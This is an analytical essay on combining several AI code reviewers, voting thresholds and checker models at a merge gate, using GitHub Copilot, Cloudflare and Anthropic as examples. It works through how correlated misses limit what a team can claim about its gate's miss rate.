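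The way GitHub chose the setups may also have widened the gap. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) explains that GitHub counts single-model setups among the possible mixtures, so the best mixture can never score lower than the best single model. But the best of many noisy scores is usually too high, and this bias tends to grow with the number of candidates. GitHub could avoid it by using some of the changes to choose the setups and the rest to compare them. Knowing the two setups' false positive rates would also help.

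GitHub's earlier evidence for mixing models comes from Rubber Duck, a feature in which GPT-5.4 criticises a Claude model's plans and code. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot CLI gets a second-opinion feature built on cross-model review* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet with Rubber Duck closed 74.7% of the performance gap between Sonnet and the stronger Opus on a set of programming tasks. The article gives no result for a second Claude model as the critic, so the improvement might have come from having any critic at all.

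### GitHub's arithmetic

GitHub uses a calculation to argue for several reviewers. If a reviewer has a 60% chance of reporting a given bug, two separate runs have an 84% chance of reporting it at least once, and three have a 94% chance. For n runs with probability p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This is correct for one bug with θ = 0.4, but not if the 60% is a reviewer's recall over many bugs of unequal difficulty. 송 reports that GitHub expects less from repetition after the third run, because each model's training leaves it with some bugs that it seldom catches. Shrinking gains alone would not show that such bugs exist, because even if all bugs were equally hard, the third run would add about 10 points and the fourth only about 4.

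The tiers' catch rates are far lower than the example might suggest. If Balanced's three reviewers missed issues independently and the checker kept every true finding, a catch rate of 61% would mean that each reviewer caught only 27%. Each of Max's eight reviewers, assuming equal recall, would have caught 13%. The reviewers could be that weak. Otherwise, their misses overlap or the combining step discards true findings. One would need a single reviewer's recall on the same changes to tell.

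Stacking helped in one production test, in which GitHub replaced Lite's single reviewer with several runs merged into one review. Help Net Security reports that recall rose by 13.6% while the cost fell by 8%. Each run must therefore have been much cheaper than the single reviewer, so more than the number of runs changed. GitHub estimates production recall from how much human review is still needed, so a defect that people also overlook would not lower the estimate.

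Running a model more times does little to catch defects that it nearly always misses. *Quel est le meilleur modèle d'IA pour la révision de code ?* summarises a test by Entelligence AI in which GPT-5.6 Luna found three quarters as many verified bugs as GPT-6 Astra at 3.6% of the cost, but missed most of the security bugs. Entelligence AI is a vendor, and it tested Luna as a single reviewer. If the result holds more widely, four Luna reviewers and a vote may not make a good security gate.

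### Any objection, enough votes, or a checker

A merge gate can block a change if any reviewer objects, if enough of them agree, or if a checker accepts at least one of their findings. When reviewers miss the same defects, the effect depends on which rule the gate uses.

The reviewer in the earlier example misses each defect in one half with probability θ = 0.1 and each defect in the other half with θ = 0.9. If the same model reads a change four times and any objection blocks it, a defect gets through only when all four readings miss it. The probability of that is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, for a hard defect and almost zero for an easy one, so on average 32.8% of defects get through.

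Now suppose that two of the four readings must agree. A defect then also gets through if only one reading reports it, which adds 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 29.2 percentage points, to the miss rate for a hard defect. The gate misses 94.8% of the hard defects and 0.4% of the easy ones, or 47.6% on average, compared with 50% for a single reviewer.

The table compares these figures with those for two other groups of four reviewers. In the first, two different models each read the code twice, and the defects that are hard for one model are unrelated to those that are hard for the other. In the second, all misses are independent. Every reviewer still misses 50% of the defects on its own.

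| Reviewers who must object | Same model, four readings | Two models, two readings each | Independent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one | 32.8% | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| at least two | 47.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| at least three | 52.4% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| all four | 67.2% | 83.2% | 93.8% |

Overlap among reviewers does the most damage when one objection is enough to block a merge. With a threshold of three or four objections, the same-model group misses fewer defects than the others, because its members also tend to catch the same defects. Adding a second model reduces misses at low thresholds but increases them at high ones. If only one of the two models can detect a defect, the defect will rarely get more than two votes, and a threshold of three will discard it. Voting can therefore discard the findings the team added the second model to get.

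Teams accept this loss because voting removes false positives. If four reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of correct changes, independently of one another, 34% of correct changes get at least one flag, but only 5% get two or more. Dong's pool of three reviewers, which did not use voting, flagged 36.0% of the correct functions. Developers would soon ignore a gate that blocked that much correct code.

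The benefit shrinks when reviewers also share false positives, as readings by one model tend to. Suppose a tenth of correct changes each have an 82% chance of being flagged in any reading, and the rest each have a 2% chance. A single reading then flags 10% of correct changes. A vote that needs two of four readings flags about the same share, because the readings mostly flag the same changes. In this invented case, the team pays for four reviews and gets almost the same false positives and misses as from one.

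GitHub illustrates the choice of threshold with a change to a cache of product data. Three reviewers make three different findings between them:

- All three report that the code gives the expiry time in seconds, although the cache expects milliseconds.
- Two report that renaming a product leaves the old name in the cache.
- One warns that the program will crash if a product is missing. This is a false positive, because a file outside the change already handles missing products.

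With a threshold of one vote, both real bugs and the false positive reach the developer. A threshold of two removes only the false positive, and a threshold of three also removes a real bug. Two is the best threshold here, but one would have been best if the lone warning had been right. Unlike a vote count, a checker that opens the other file can determine whether that warning is right.

In Balanced and Max, Copilot uses such a checker. Releasebot reprints GitHub's statement that checking costs more than voting and produced higher-quality findings in its experiments. A checker can dismiss a true finding too. Let k be the chance that it keeps a true report of a given defect. With n readings by one model, and averaging over all defects,

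share of defects that get through = 1 − mean[(1 − θⁿ)·k]

Suppose the checker in the two-difficulty example keeps every true report of an easy defect but only half of the true reports of hard defects. The gate then misses 41.4% of defects. It would miss 32.8% if the checker kept every true report, and 47.6% with the two-vote threshold instead of a checker. Even this flawed checker leads to fewer misses than the vote, but this comparison doesn't count the false positives each lets through.

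The checker's base model also matters, because the checker may rely on the same false assumption that led a reviewer to miss the defect. Claude, which affirmed the swapped fuel reserves in Zietsman's experiment, would probably dismiss another reviewer's correct report of that bug. In Balanced, the reviewers and the checker all come from OpenAI and may share a base model. Using a different vendor only for the checker cannot recover defects that no reviewer reported. A team can estimate k by recording the findings the checker dismisses and having a person examine a sample.

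### Other stacks in use

Adding reviewers does not always mean that more of them look for a given defect. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that runs up to seven specialist reviewers on each change, covering security, performance, documentation and other subjects. A coordinator, also a language model, removes duplicate findings, rates their severity and posts one comment. The system can block a merge over serious problems, and Cloudflare has used it on tens of thousands of changes.

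In Cloudflare's system, only one of the seven reviewers may be looking for security flaws. If the security specialist misses a flaw, the documentation specialist will probably not report it, whichever model each one runs on. The chance of catching the flaw then depends mainly on the security specialist and on whether the coordinator rates the problem as serious. In a comparison with Copilot's Lite, Cloudflare's seven reviewers are therefore closer to one review of each subject than to seven reviews of everything.

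Anthropic relies much more on one vendor's models for Claude Code, its coding product. According to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, Claude writes about 90% of the code and reviews every pull request before a person looks at it. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A finding that gets enough votes becomes a comment, and any single comment blocks the merge until someone fixes the problem or gives a reason for closing it.

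If the Claude agents share a blind spot, a defect could get past the writer, the reviewers and the voters. Besides these agents, Anthropic uses tests and a separate security review, and failed tests or open findings block a merge. A classifier rates the risk of each change. Low-risk changes need no human approval, medium-risk changes need approval from one person, and high-risk changes need it from two. Employees usually use new features before customers do, and the team can switch off a faulty feature.

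Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled and the share that Anthropic later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, but the revert rate only counts problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reverting. The mix of changes may also have shifted towards safer ones. Because all the layers ran at once, the figures cannot show how much the AI reviewers contributed.

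Defects can also escape when changes are sorted by risk. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes a setting that matches the depth of review to each pull request and gives routine changes a quick pass. If a dangerous change looks routine, the more thorough reviewers never read it, so testing only those reviewers would overstate the protection.

Vendors differ on how much authority an AI reviewer should have. GitLab lets teams authorize its reviewer, Duo, to approve a change, but does not count that approval towards the required number. Anthropic sells a tool that can approve routine changes under a team's own policy. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026), Anthropic advises most customers to run it in observe-only mode first. A team could use that period to compare the tool's decisions with those of its human reviewers, though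 the comparison would not reveal defects that both missed.

### What a team can claim about its gate

If three reviewers each miss 10% of defects, the share that gets past all three at the merge gate can be anywhere from zero to 10%. Multiplying the rates gives 0.1%, but that assumes the reviewers' misses are independent. Suppose a tenth of the defects are hard for all three, and each reviewer misses 82% of those and 2% of the rest. Each still misses 10% overall, but if their misses are otherwise independent, all three miss 5.5% of defects, 55 times the rate that multiplication gives.

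GitHub calls its reviewers independent because they work separately, but they may still tend to miss the same defects. To show how well the merge gate works, a team needs to test the whole stack on known defects, with the same models, prompts and combining rule that it will use in practice. The team should count only the findings that the vote or the checker keeps, since a finding that Copilot discards does not help the developer.

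Even a perfect result in such a test supports only a limited claim:

1. If the gate's true miss rate is p, the chance that it catches all of n defects is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. For any higher p, a perfect result would be less likely than that.
3. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With n = 300, the bound is 0.99%.

If none of 300 representative defects got past all the reviewers, the team could therefore claim a joint miss rate below about 1%. This assumes that one objection is enough to block a merge. If the gate uses a vote or a checker instead, the same calculation applies to the defects it lets through. One miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. To support the figure of 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 defects with no misses. GitHub's tiers are far from that level. GitHub estimates that Max lets a third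 of issues through, so a gate that performed similarly would miss about 100 of 300.

The calculation also assumes that the defects resemble those that reach the gate and that each is a separate case. Obvious defects that the tests would have caught make the gate look better than it is, and so do near-copies. If the 300 defects came from 100 mistakes with three versions of each, and the gate always caught or missed all three versions together, the bound would be about 3%. A team that adjusts its prompts until the gate catches all 300 needs a fresh set for the final test, and it needs to test again when a vendor changes the model. All these figures concern accidental defects, not code written to evade review.

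A miss rate also differs from the share of merged changes that contain a defect. If 10% of proposed changes are defective, and the gate misses a third of them but blocks no correct changes, about 3.6% of merged changes will be defective. At the same miss rate, a team whose proposed changes are defective twice as often will merge about twice as many defects.

### Another model, a test or a person

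The value of an additional check depends on how often it catches defects that the existing checks miss, which can be very different from its recall over all defects. In the two-difficulty example, 32.8% of the defects remain after four readings by the model, and nearly all of them are hard. A fifth reading by the same model has a recall of 50% over all defects but catches only about a tenth of the remaining defects, so it lowers the gate's miss rate to 29.5%.

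Suppose the team adds automated tests instead, and the tests catch 30% of defects regardless of how hard those defects are for the model to detect. The miss rate falls to 23.0%. The tests have lower recall than the model but remove three times as many of the remaining defects. Another model could do equally well if different defects were hard for it, and tests could do worse if the same model wrote them from the faulty code. If the specification leaves out a rule, an executable example of that rule, or a person who knows it, will probably help more than any number of models that don't apply it.

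GitHub also combines AI reviewers with a different kind of automatic check. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) describes CodeQL, a tool that builds a model of the code and searches it for known patterns of vulnerability. GitHub's AI scan looks for flaws in business logic and covers languages that CodeQL does not. The two could miss quite different defects, as students who read code and students who tested it did in Littlewood and colleagues' data. The article does not report how far the two tools' misses overlap.

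The larger Max stack costs $6.72 more per review than Balanced and, by GitHub's estimate, catches six more issues in every hundred. The same money would pay for about four minutes of an engineer who costs $100 an hour. That might be enough time to notice that a routine change does the wrong thing, but it would not be enough to read a long and complicated change.

A team can compare these options on its own code by running each one after the existing stack, on the same set of known defects, and counting how many more defects the gate stops. One option should be another review by a model already in the stack, and the team should also run every option on correct changes.
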